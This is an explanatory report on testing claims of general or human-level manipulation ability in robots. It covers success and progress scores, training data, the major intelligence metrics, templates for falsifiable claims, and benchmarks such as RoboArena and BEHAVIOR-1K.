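# Measuring general-purpose adaptability in robots against human performance

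## How robots are trained and tested

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts through a real or simulated body. Many current tests use an arm with a gripper for manual tasks such as stacking dishes, folding clothes or plugging in cables. Most industrial robots follow scripts. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Newer robots learn from recorded examples, and some developers claim that these robots have general or human-level physical ability. To test such a claim, an evaluator has to measure how well the robot handles tasks its developers did not prepare it for and compare the result with what people can do.

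### One trial from start to finish

A robot's policy is the program that turns its instruction and what it senses into movements. For example, the policy of a robot arm might receive a line of text ("put the cup on the shelf") and a set of camera images. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), a collection of simulated test tasks, a single arm has two external cameras and a third on its wrist. The policy outputs a string of numbers, such as the position and rotation the gripper should move to next. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras send new images, and the cycle repeats.

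A robot's control cycle has to run quickly. According to the website Understanding Robots, the largest version of RT-2, a 2023 policy from Google researchers, produced only one to three commands a second, far too few for many manual tasks. π0, a later and much smaller policy from the company Physical Intelligence, computes one second of movement in 73 milliseconds.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, describes the steps in a kitchen task similar to putting a cup on a shelf. The system must identify the right object, bring the arm to it, line up the gripper, grasp the object securely, and then carry it and set it down without losing it. A mistake at any step can ruin the attempt, though the robot can usually still correct the mistake.

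Each attempt, which researchers call a trial or rollout, ends when the cup stands on the shelf, time runs out, or the person in charge stops it. Somebody then puts the cup back at a starting position (the reset), and the next trial begins. Evaluators run many trials because a single one provides little evidence. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 trials on physical robots, and generally 200 in simulation, for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

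Evaluators calculate two scores from such a series. The success rate is the share of trials the robot fully completed. The progress score is the average partial credit, which evaluators award for intermediate steps. For example, reaching, grasping, lifting and placing the cup might each earn a quarter of the credit. A robot that finishes five of ten trials and gets only as far as grasping in the other five would then have a success rate of 50% and a progress score of 75%. The gap can be large in practice. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), which describes the company's attempt at a set of household challenges, reports an average success rate of 52% and average progress of 72%. Readers who mistake the progress score for the success rate will think the robot was much more dependable than it was.

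Both scores also depend on choices unrelated to the robot. The TRI team found that its policies turned a mug right side up more often on physical robots than in simulation, where one would expect the task to be easier. The likely reason is that the simulation cut off each trial at a fixed time, while a human operator decided when to end the physical trials. When the researchers applied the simulation's time limit to the physical trials, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. They also warn that an evaluator can raise or lower any absolute success rate by widening the range of starting positions or changing the number of training examples. They made their own tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see.

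### Learning from demonstrations

Most policies learn by behaviour cloning, which means learning to reproduce recorded examples of a task, called demonstrations. A demonstration is a series of time steps, each of which pairs the camera and joint sensor readings with the movement that followed. People usually record demonstrations by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot remotely.

Recording demonstrations by hand is laborious. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour a cup of coffee. After each pour he checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. If he spills, he deletes the recording. To vary the data, he moves the mug and changes what is on the counter. His employer, the startup Encord,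 charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for such recordings. Simulation can eliminate this labour. For *Colosseum V2*, a planning program with access to the exact state of the simulated scene generated the demonstrations.

How the demonstrations vary affects any later test. If Flores never moved the mug, a policy trained on his recordings might fail when someone else moves it. If he put the mug everywhere a tester is likely to put it, a success shows only that the policy can repeat what it learned.

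### Three kinds of system

The simplest design is a policy trained from scratch on demonstrations of a single task, typically hundreds or thousands of them. Such policies can master difficult work, including handling soft or transparent objects, but the TRI team describes them as brittle when the task or the surroundings change.

Other developers first train a single policy on many tasks, a stage called pretraining. They then usually add fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on data for a specific task. The most common type of pretrained policy is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which starts from a model that already handles images and text and learns to output robot movements directly. According to Understanding Robots, RT-2 was the first VLA, and its developers trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Some companies start from a video-generation model instead, and derive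 the robot's movements from the model's predictions of what a scene will look like next.

The Toyota experiment gives a fair idea of how much pretraining helps. The researchers pretrained their policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them, and compared them with single-task policies in blind, randomised trials. On 16 simulated tasks also used in pretraining, the fine-tuned policies were clearly better on only three under ordinary conditions, but on ten when the team altered the conditions to differ from the training data. Without fine-tuning, the advantage largely vanished. The pretrained policy did about as well as the single-task ones when averaged over the simulated tasks, and worse on physical robots under ordinary conditions. The team later discovered an error in how it had prepared the pretraining data, which may have depressed those last results. Rivière and Denain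 found the same reliance on fine-tuning across the industry in early 2026, at least for the harder tasks. They advise readers to assume that a robot will not succeed in new places or on new objects unless its developer has explicitly shown that it can.

A language-model agent instead uses a general-purpose language model, the kind that answers questions and writes software, to control the robot by calling tools or writing code. The idea goes back at least to SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a request such as cleaning up a spill into small steps. The model could not move the robot itself, so other software turned steps such as "pick up a rag" into motion.

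Today's agents can control robots in more ways, and Berman and colleagues tested several. A model can issue low-level movement commands one by one, write a program that controls the robot, supervise an existing policy, or train a new one. The choice greatly affected performance. With direct commands to a simulated arm, the best model they tested completed 5.5% of its kitchen tasks, and several completed none. A specialised vision-language-action (VLA) model reaches 86% on the benchmark from which those tasks came. Berman and colleagues concluded that a model's score depended as much on the robot body and the control interface as on the model. Evaluators therefore have to report the harness, the software that connects a model to the robot and determines which commands it can give and how often.

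Those figures date from July 2026 and no longer describe the best models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, can specify gripper positions well enough to have briefly ranked above specialised policies on one benchmark, but it pauses for seconds at a time between movements. The Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a humanoid robot that cleared away spoiled milk in a kitchen for which it had no training data. Astra chose among five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and a laptop calculated the arm's movements. This is an impressive use of existing skills in a new place, but the team had shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and the robot stood still while the model computed its next step.

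### Simulated and physical tests

Physical testing is slow because every trial needs a robot and a person to reset the scene afterward. The essay *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that tests of language models don't need this resetting. In a simulator, software resets the scene instantly and can also compute the score. The Toyota study consisted of 1,800 physical trials and 47,000 simulated ones, by Rivière and Denain's count.

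Simulated objects do not look or move exactly like real ones, and small differences can decide whether a grasp holds. A simulator also allows things that are impossible in the real world. Berman and colleagues paused simulated time while the language model computed its next command, to find out how well it could do if speed were no obstacle. This is a huge concession for a legged robot that has to keep its balance. They estimate that real-time control needs about 83 commands a second, and the models managed fewer than one. The pause matters much less for an arm bolted to a table, since a cup on a shelf usually stays where it is. A simulated score is therefore good evidence about which of two policies is better under the simulator's rules, but weaker evidence about how either would perform in a real kitchen.

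### Moravec's paradox and the coffee test

Tests of general ability in robots use cups and towels largely because of Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. On November 20, 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood since 1859, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Less than two weeks later, a robot folding towels was also news. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described a purpose-built robot in a French industrial laundry that folded towels for 18 hours with a success rate of 99.5%, at 68% of a human worker's pace.

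According to Physical Intelligence, evolution tuned human brains for handling objects, so people do it without noticing the difficulty and therefore cannot put the skill into words. Nobody writes out how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, so a model trained on text from the web has little to learn from. Manual tasks thus seem useful as tests of general ability, since they require knowledge that a system cannot have read.

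If the second explanation is right, though, and the obstacle is a shortage of data, a developer can remove it for any one task by collecting data for that task. This has already happened with the "Robot Olympics", a set of chores devised by Benjie Holson, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, which he expected to require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most tasks and produced at least initial solutions to many of them using only cameras. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. The company calls its result a good test of generalist ability, partly because an outsider picked the tasks. That claim has some merit. When the company fine-tuned a standard vision-language model on the same tasks without any robot pretraining, the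 model never succeeded and averaged 9% progress, so broad pretraining evidently mattered. But the company also trained its robots on demonstrations of the same tasks on which it then scored them.

The "coffee test" grew out of a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Wozniak often gets credit for the test, but a participant in a 2009 workshop on artificial general intelligence turned his remark into one, by the participant's own account in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) published the rules. The robot starts at the front door of a stranger's home. It has to get itself invited in, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and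 serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

Adams and colleagues thought the test would be very hard to cheat. They argued that nobody could afford to program the movements for every coffee maker in every kitchen, so the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. That was a reasonable assumption in 2012, but it is weaker now that companies pay people to spend all day pouring coffee with remotely controlled robot arms, recording the movements to train robots. Pouring coffee at one counter is much easier than making it in a stranger's kitchen, but a developer could buy recordings from many kitchens and end up with a robot that makes coffee almost anywhere and does little else.

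### What a success rate leaves out

Two robots might each put a cup on a shelf in nine trials out of ten. If one learned from 500 demonstrations with that cup and shelf, while the other had never been in the room and received only the instruction, only the second result is evidence of general ability. An evaluator therefore needs to know, besides the success rate, whether each robot was trained on the task and whether it had been in the room before.

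A test task's novelty is its distance from everything the system was trained on or prepared for. The system's experience budget is all the data, practice and human help it received before and during the test. The coffee test addresses novelty by requiring an unfamiliar house. Adams and colleagues suppose that a 10-year-old would need about a week of demonstrations and practice in various homes, but they set no limit on the robot's experience.

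## Stating the claim so that a test can refute it

In May 2026, the robotics company Genesis AI announced GENE-26.5, a model it described as the first to give robots "human-level physical manipulation capabilities" (Genesis AI, 2026). Manipulation means handling objects with arms and hands. As evidence, the company released a video of seven activities: cooking a 20-step meal, making a smoothie, pipetting in a laboratory, bundling wires, solving a Rubik's Cube, picking up four objects with one hand, and playing the piano. The announcement gave no success rates and did not identify any person or group whose performance the robot had matched.

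Suppose an outsider asks the robot to iron a shirt and it burns the shirt. Genesis AI could reply that ironing was never part of the claim, that the robot needed some training first, or that people burn shirts too. Before a tester can refute the claim, someone has to specify which tasks it covers, which people it refers to, how much preparation the robot gets and how often it has to succeed.

### What "human-level" leaves open

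The company's wording varies. Genesis AI's *GENE-26.5* (2026), a technical post dated a day after the announcement, describes progress "towards human-level capability" and calls the model an early step. A single model performed all the tasks except playing the piano, for which the company trained a separate policy in simulation to test its control system. Yet the announcement lists the piano among the model's human-level skills. It also says the Rubik's Cube requires high-speed reasoning, although separate software chose the moves and the model only carried them out.

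"Human" is just as vague. Almost any adult can pick up four small objects, but many cannot solve a Rubik's Cube or crack an egg with one hand. A robot could therefore beat most people at one of the seven activities and lose to most at another. Professional cooks and laboratory technicians would set a different standard.

To prepare, Genesis AI and its partners collected over 200,000 hours of data, including recordings from sensor gloves and wearable cameras. For most of the harder skills, the company then added as much as an hour of robot data on the task itself. According to Soha's *Robot đã biết nấu ăn và chơi piano*, a Vietnamese news report, the company acknowledged that the robot needs separate training for each task. A complex skill lasting 30 seconds requires several hours of human data and less than half an hour of robot data. Learning at this rate may well be impressive, but it is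 different from doing an unfamiliar task without training for it first.

Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control* relays some success rates from an interview with Business Insider. Many individual steps succeed 90% to 95% of the time, but cracking an egg one-handed and moving sliced tomatoes with a knife succeed only 50% to 60% of the time. The robot works at 60% to 70% of normal human speed. Small failure rates add up over a long task. If 18 steps of a 20-step meal each succeeded 95% of the time and the other two 60%, a robot that could not recover from mistakes would finish the meal about one time in seven. The actual completion rate may be higher, because robots can often retry a step, but Genesis AI's announcement and technical post do not give it.

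Google DeepMind uses similar language to Genesis AI, advertising "human-level dexterity" in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, was more specific in August 2026, when he admitted that his company's robots are less efficient than human workers and need retraining for every new task (Fortune, 2026). Both claims are easy to check. A single new task done well without retraining would refute the second.

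A developer who claims that a robot has general ability might mean that it succeeds in many situations, learns new skills quickly, or has no strange gaps in what it can do. These meanings draw on an older debate about what general intelligence is. Researchers have defined each one mathematically, and the three definitions can rank the same robots differently.

### Success across many environments

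Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is everything it interacts with, and it sends back a reward that measures how well the agent is doing. Their formula adds up the agent's expected rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

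Here π is the agent and μ an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for most of the total. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.

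The formula gives a low score to a system that excels in only one environment. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. It earns a very high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that remembers which actions led to reward would score higher, because it earns a little reward in almost every environment.

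They justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An agent that reasons this way tends to do well in simple environments, so the formula rewards it for doing well there. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting is also awkward for a robot tester. A simulated towel takes a longer program to describe than a simulated block, so tasks with towels would count for less, and it is hard to see why they should.

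Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test difficult to build. A tester can still use the definition's requirement of breadth. A claim of general ability has to cover a range of situations, and a finite test can only sample that range.

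### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects that most AI tests measure skill, which a developer can give a program without making it adaptable. His simplest example is a lookup table that stores recorded situations, each with a suitable action. When a new situation arrives, the program finds the closest match and repeats the stored action. With unlimited recordings, it could master any video game, yet it would have almost no ability to deal with anything its developer had not covered. An engineer can also produce skill by solving the problem and writing the solution into the program.

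Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. After OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. The system could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

He proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Without its weights for the value of each task, and its averaging over the different ways training might go, his formula is:

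intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

A task that the system fails to learn to a set level of skill contributes zero. Chollet defines the other terms by comparing them with the shortest program that solves the task:

- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of that solution still missing once one has both the system as it was before training and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. If a mug never moved during the demonstrations, the simplest program reaches for one fixed place, so the difficulty is zero unless the tester moves the mug.
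- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contained before it began training on the task, whether an engineer put it there or the system acquired it in earlier training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training. If a fast learner absorbs what it needs in ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred, the formula charges the first for ten and the second for a hundred.

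Under Chollet's formula, a robot that could already fold any towel when it left the factory would score poorly on towel folding, because it would have nothing left to learn. That robot would still be useful to a laundry, and Chollet accepts that adding data is a fair strategy for anyone who only wants the skill. His formula measures adaptability, so it is relevant to a claim that a robot can cope with unfamiliar work but has little relevance to a claim that it does a particular job well.

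He also does not present it as the only correct definition. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Both points seem right, and a tester needs to assume only the second.

The denominator, which combines priors and experience, is harder to measure. In theory both are expressed as shares of the shortest solution, but nobody can find that solution for folding a towel, let alone work out how much of it a robot already contains. Genesis AI's system has a model trained on human recordings, a controller that responds within a few milliseconds and, for the cube, separate solving software. Its developers are also building a robot hand the size and shape of a human one. A person brings an evolved body and years of childhood play.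 It is unclear how many hours of demonstrations a well-shaped hand is worth. Chollet concedes that fully measuring priors is generally impractical, and advises comparing only systems with similar priors and listing those priors explicitly.

Robots and people do not meet that condition well. A tester can still use the idea by reporting each kind of preparation separately, in hours or numbers of demonstrations, without adding them into one figure. Chollet's requirements for a fair comparison also apply here. Both sides must be able to learn the same tasks, and the tester must fix one level of skill and compare how much experience each side needs to reach it. He adds that neither the system nor its developers should know the test tasks in advance.

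### Evenness across kinds of task

An average score can hide a complete inability to do some kinds of task. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore calculates both capability, which is how much a system can do, and generality, which is how consistently it succeeds at everything up to a certain level of difficulty.

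To calculate them, the tester gives every task a difficulty and plots the success rate against it. Capability is the area under the curve. A perfectly general system would succeed at everything up to some point and fail at everything beyond it, so its curve would look like a single downward step. The average difficulty of its successes would then be exactly half its capability. If a system fails at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones, that average is higher. A quantity called spread measures the excess:

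spread = √[(2 × average difficulty of successes − capability) × capability]

Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so a smaller spread means a more general system.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried this with 48 people and 12 computer programs on letter series, puzzles in which the solver continues a sequence. Two of the programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet. They solved some hard series of that type but missed easy ones built on another pattern, so they had high capability but were less general than most of the people. A robot trained heavily on one family of movements could show the same profile.

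The paper also warns against judging evenness from a table of task scores. Two imaginary systems both average 62.5% over six tasks. The first looks more general because its scores are similar on all six, but it fails every problem of one particular kind, and those problems are scattered across the tasks. The second fails two tasks entirely because the tasks differ in difficulty, and it consistently solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones.

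The test therefore depends on the difficulty scale, and manual tasks can be ranked in more than one way. A scale based on how hard tasks are for people would put folding a towel near the bottom and solving a Rubik's Cube near the top. A scale based on how often existing robots fail could rank them very differently, because tasks that are easy for people are often hard for robots (Moravec's paradox). A claim about human-level ability should probably use the human scale, so that "easy" means easy for the people in the comparison.

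### Two robots with the same score

A hypothetical test has four kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening drawers, folding cloth and bundling cables. Each kind has one task at each of four difficulty levels, for 16 tasks in all. The even robot completes the two easier tasks of every kind and fails the rest. The uneven robot completes every block and drawer task and fails every cloth and cable task. Both complete eight of the 16 tasks, or 50%.

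Suppose difficulty in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure runs from 0 to 4, with each level covering one unit. The even robot always succeeds up to difficulty 2 and never beyond it, so its capability is 2. The uneven robot succeeds half the time across the whole range, so its capability is also 2. The even robot's successes have an average difficulty of 1, which gives a spread of zero. The uneven robot's successes have an average difficulty of 2, which gives a spread of √[(4 − 2) × 2] = 2. The even robot is more general by this measure because its spread is smaller.

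A small version of Legg and Hutter's measure uses only these 16 tasks, with a reward of 1 for success. If each level of difficulty adds one bit of complexity, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the even robot earns 80% of the possible total while the uneven robot earns 50%. If cloth and cables also take three more bits to describe than blocks and drawers, each cloth or cable task counts for an eighth as much, and the uneven robot moves ahead with 89%, even though neither robot has changed.

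Chollet's measure depends on facts that the score sheet does not contain. Suppose the even robot's developer recorded demonstrations of all 16 tasks in nearly the same conditions as the test, while the uneven robot learned from a few demonstrations in another room. For each task the even robot completes, generalisation difficulty might be 0.1, priors 0.5 and experience 0.5, which gives 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1. For the uneven robot, the values might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5. Each robot completes only half the tasks, so the averages over all 16 are 0.05 and 0.25. If the two robots had swapped training histories, the ranking would reverse.

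| Measure | Even robot | Uneven robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Universal intelligence, all kinds of task equally complex | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Universal intelligence, cloth and cables more complex | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Chollet's efficiency, with the training described above | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Capability | 2 | 2 |
| Spread (lower is more general) | 0 | 2 |

The inputs are invented, and no tester could measure most of them for a real robot. But the disagreement would remain even with better inputs, because the metrics measure different things. A developer who calls a robot "general" has to choose a metric before the test. Otherwise, the developer could see the results first and pick whichever metric makes the robot look best.

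### Whether general intelligence requires a body

Some people would say that a system without physical skill cannot be generally intelligent, however well it writes or proves theorems. Chollet's conditions can support this view. He argues that it makes sense to compare a system with human intelligence only if it can learn the same range of tasks as a typical person, and a typical person can learn to cook, sew and change a tyre. The coffee test rests on a similar idea.

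Others treat physical skill as a separate matter. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), use the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult as their standard and leave out bodily skills. In support of this view, a person who loses the use of their hands does not become less intelligent. Chollet's own test, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, requires no body, and he warns against constraints unrelated to intelligence, such as reaction speed, that favour one side.

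Legg and Hutter's definition falls in between. It allows any sensors and any means of acting, so an agent needs no particular body. But a robot arm in a kitchen can be one of the environments, and an agent that controls it badly loses reward there. Under this definition, a language model's failure to control an arm counts against the model. A critic could blame a poor arm or a slow connection instead, which is a good reason to test the same model with more than one body and harness.

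The argument about the hands is persuasive, but it concerns a person who has lost the means of acting. It doesn't settle how to judge a system that has a good body and cannot learn to use it. A robot tester does not need to decide what general intelligence requires, because the claim "This robot can learn unfamiliar manual tasks as well as an adult can" is testable whatever the answer. A developer who presents a folded towel as evidence of general intelligence, or a high score on written puzzles as evidence of physical competence, is confusing that claim with a claim about general intelligence.

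### A template for a testable claim

A claim becomes testable when it specifies five things. The example below turns "human-level manipulation" into a claim about kitchen work. Its numbers are illustrative, and a developer could reasonably choose others, as long as it does so before the test.

| Part of the claim | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task range | The kinds of task, how hard they are and who selects them | Two-handed kitchen tasks that take a person under five minutes; an outside evaluator selects 20, covering five kinds of task at similar levels of difficulty |
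| Novelty | How the tasks differ from everything the developer prepared for | The evaluator chooses the tasks, utensils and kitchen after the developer has stopped changing the pretrained model |
| Experience budget | The data, practice and human help the robot may receive | For each task, three hours of recordings of people and 30 minutes of robot data; the developer also discloses its earlier training data |
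| Human reference | The people, their equipment and their instructions | Twenty adults who cook at home every week, working in the same kitchen from the same instructions, with one practice attempt |
| Threshold | The result that counts as success | On at least 18 of the 20 tasks, the robot's success rate is no more than ten percentage points below the people's, and it takes at most twice as long |

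The threshold applies to each task separately because an average would let the uneven robot offset its failures with cloth by excelling with blocks. If the robot falls short on three tasks, the claim is false, and neither side has to argue about what "human-level" means. The experience budget favors the robot, which gets hours of data while people get one practice attempt. To claim human-level learning as well as human-level performance, a developer would have to accept a much smaller budget.

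Genesis AI's published figures come close to a narrower claim of this kind. After several hours of recordings of people and less than half an hour of robot data for each complex skill, its robot completes most steps of a cooking routine 90% to 95% of the time, at 60% to 70% of human speed. An outsider with access to the robot could check these figures, but would first need to know whose speed the company meant, since a chef chops tomatoes much faster than a beginner.

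## Choosing the tasks and the testbed

The example claim about kitchen work left the choice of 20 tasks to an outside evaluator. That evaluator also needs a testbed, which is the robot, objects, scenes, reset procedure and rules used in the trials. Most evaluators pick an existing test and accept its designers' choices.

### Why more tasks help more than more trials

A success rate generalises only to the population the tasks were drawn from. The average over 20 tasks drawn at random from a list of 500 kitchen chores is evidence about all 500, but if the evaluator picks 20 that look interesting, nobody can say what larger set the average describes.

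A random draw still leaves some error. With T tasks and n trials on each, the variance of the average success rate is

variance = B/T + W/(T × n)

B is the variance of the robot's true success rates across tasks, and W is the average variance of a single trial within a task. Running more trials on the same tasks shrinks only the second term.

In an extreme case, a robot always succeeds at 60% of chores and always fails at the rest, so W is zero and B is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An evaluator who runs 100 trials on each of ten tasks might treat them as 1,000 independent trials and report a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The true standard error is √(0.24/10), or about 15 points. Spreading the same 1,000 trials over 100 tasks would reduce the true standard error to about 5 points.

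Real policies' performance also varies a lot between tasks. The policy described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) earned at least 75% of the available credit on 13 simulated chores and none on eight others. The mix of tasks can also decide which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra briefly led specialised policies on the 42-task RoboDojo benchmark because of the tasks that needed general knowledge. Understanding Robots points out that another model might have ranked first if the benchmark had included a couple more tasks of the kind Astra was weak at.

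### What physical trials cost

Physical tests tend to have few tasks because the trials are slow. According to Understanding Robots, the startup Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials with six robots, and the independent evaluator Robocurve tests models on only six tasks. In simulation, Larchenko and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of whole household chores in about 20 hours on eight machines, for about $300.

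Physical testing costs more than simulation, but it exposes robots to conditions nobody thought to simulate. A Fauna Robotics robot tripped on a very high-friction carpet, though it could walk on almost any other floor. A simulator would have caught this only if its designers had thought to include that carpet.

A single laboratory can keep the lighting, camera angles and table the same for every policy, which makes small differences between policies easier to detect, but the result might depend on that room. Spreading the trials over many sites gives more variety but less control.

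Evaluators also have to choose between short actions and whole chores. Picking up a cup takes seconds, so they can run many trials and see exactly which skill is missing. A whole chore tests whether the robot can string skills together and recover when something goes wrong. But one early mistake can hide what the robot would have done well afterwards. Larchenko and colleagues found that many of their trials ended after a single failed grasp.

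### Standard objects and boards

The simplest way to make results comparable is to have every laboratory use the same objects. In 2015 researchers at Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley released the YCB object set, a collection of 77 items with 3D models of them. It includes food packages such as a mustard bottle, tools such as a power drill, kitchenware and toys.

YCB standardizes only the objects. It comes with sample protocols, for example for setting a table or pouring from a pitcher, but each has its own scoring and number of trials, and other researchers can write new ones. Results on YCB objects therefore do not produce a single ranking of systems.

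The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also fixed the layout. Its assembly task boards hold parts like those in small machines. One has pegs, gears, nuts and electrical connectors, and others add belts and cables. The robot has to insert, thread or route each part. The evaluator can time the work and easily judge success, since a connector is either fully plugged in or not. Robot competitions have used versions of the boards with their own rules and time limits, so a score is hard to interpret without the rules of the event.

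*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) places YCB among the tests that rely on detailed manuals for reproducing a set-up, and argues that such tests usually cover too few tasks and scenes to measure a general policy. Developers can also obtain the objects or build a board and practise for months, in which case a high score is weak evidence of adaptability.

### RoboArena: blind comparisons at many sites

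RoboArena uses the same robot setup at every site and leaves almost everything else open. The setup, called a DROID station, is a single arm with a two-fingered gripper and several cameras, mounted on a wheeled table. Many universities already own one.

A central server picks two policies at random and assigns them to an evaluator, who does not know which they are. The evaluator sets up any scene, writes any instruction, and runs the policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. They then give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, pick the better one and explain the choice. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because its movements looked more confident.

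To turn these preferences into ratings, one can use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same curve on a different scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91%.

The basic model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, but here they don't. If a task is so easy that both policies succeed, or so hard that both fail, the evaluator's preference is weak evidence of which policy is stronger. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort tasks into hidden categories, each with its own difficulty, and estimate the chance that policy A succeeds where policy B fails. They infer the categories from the preference data alone. Their rankings were more accurate than ordinary Elo or Bradley-Terry rankings.

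Evaluators at seven universities made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. For each comparison, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials and produced a full ranking to check the pairwise one against. The pairwise ranking was much closer to the full ranking than the ranking from a conventional test was, which used 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. This is encouraging, though the pairwise method had an advantage because the full ranking came from the same tasks and evaluators.

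RoboArena had grown to 3,883 sessions and 10,783 trials by July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). As it grew, some teams tried to game it. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The leaderboard now marks models with few comparisons, including one from the Chinese startup Spirit that was competing for first place.

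Even a secure first place would show only that a policy beats its rivals, since the best of several poor policies still gets a high Elo rating. The meaning of a rating also shifts over time, because evaluators can set harder tasks as policies improve. Scenes differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a single change, such as moving a camera. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a newer distributed test, notes that RoboArena covers only one type of robot. RoboColosseum's open track can direct trials to pairs of policies whose order is still uncertain.

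### BEHAVIOR-1K: household chores in simulation

Stanford University's BEHAVIOR-1K defines 1,000 household activities using survey data about where people would most like help from robots, according to The Decoder's *BEHAVIOR-1K is set to become for robotics what ImageNet was*. The simulator has more than 50 environments and over 10,000 objects, and it can represent liquids, cloth and heat.

A formal description of each activity lists the conditions that must hold at the end. A trial succeeds if all of them hold. Otherwise the robot earns partial credit, which the organisers call the Q-score, for the share of conditions it met.

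The yearly competition uses only part of the list. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* had 100 activities in seven scenes. The standard robot was a wheeled machine with two arms, and policies received only camera images, depth and the state of the robot's own body. The organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of each activity, 1,950 hours in total. The time limit was 1.5 times the average length of the demonstrations, which was nearly six minutes. People recorded the demonstrations by teleoperation, so the limit was not based on how fast a person could do the chore by hand.

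He, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the official results in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*. The winning team, The North Star, had a success rate of 48.2% and a progress score of 68.3%. Their own team, IF1001, came second with 41.2% and 61.5%. The 2025 winner scored only 12.4% and 26.0%, on 50 activities and with a longer time limit.

Most of IF1001's gain over the 2025 winner is real progress on the same chores, rather than an effect of the 50 activities added in 2026. In its own tests, IF1001 completed 38.1% of the older activities, three times the 2025 winner's rate. The new activities were slightly easier for it, and it completed 43.8% of them.

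Language-model agents are not far behind. A system built on GPT-6 Astra, cited by He and colleagues, completed 37% of the 100 activities in its developers' own test, trying each activity once. It took more than 400 minutes per activity, including preparation.

#### Public and hidden instances

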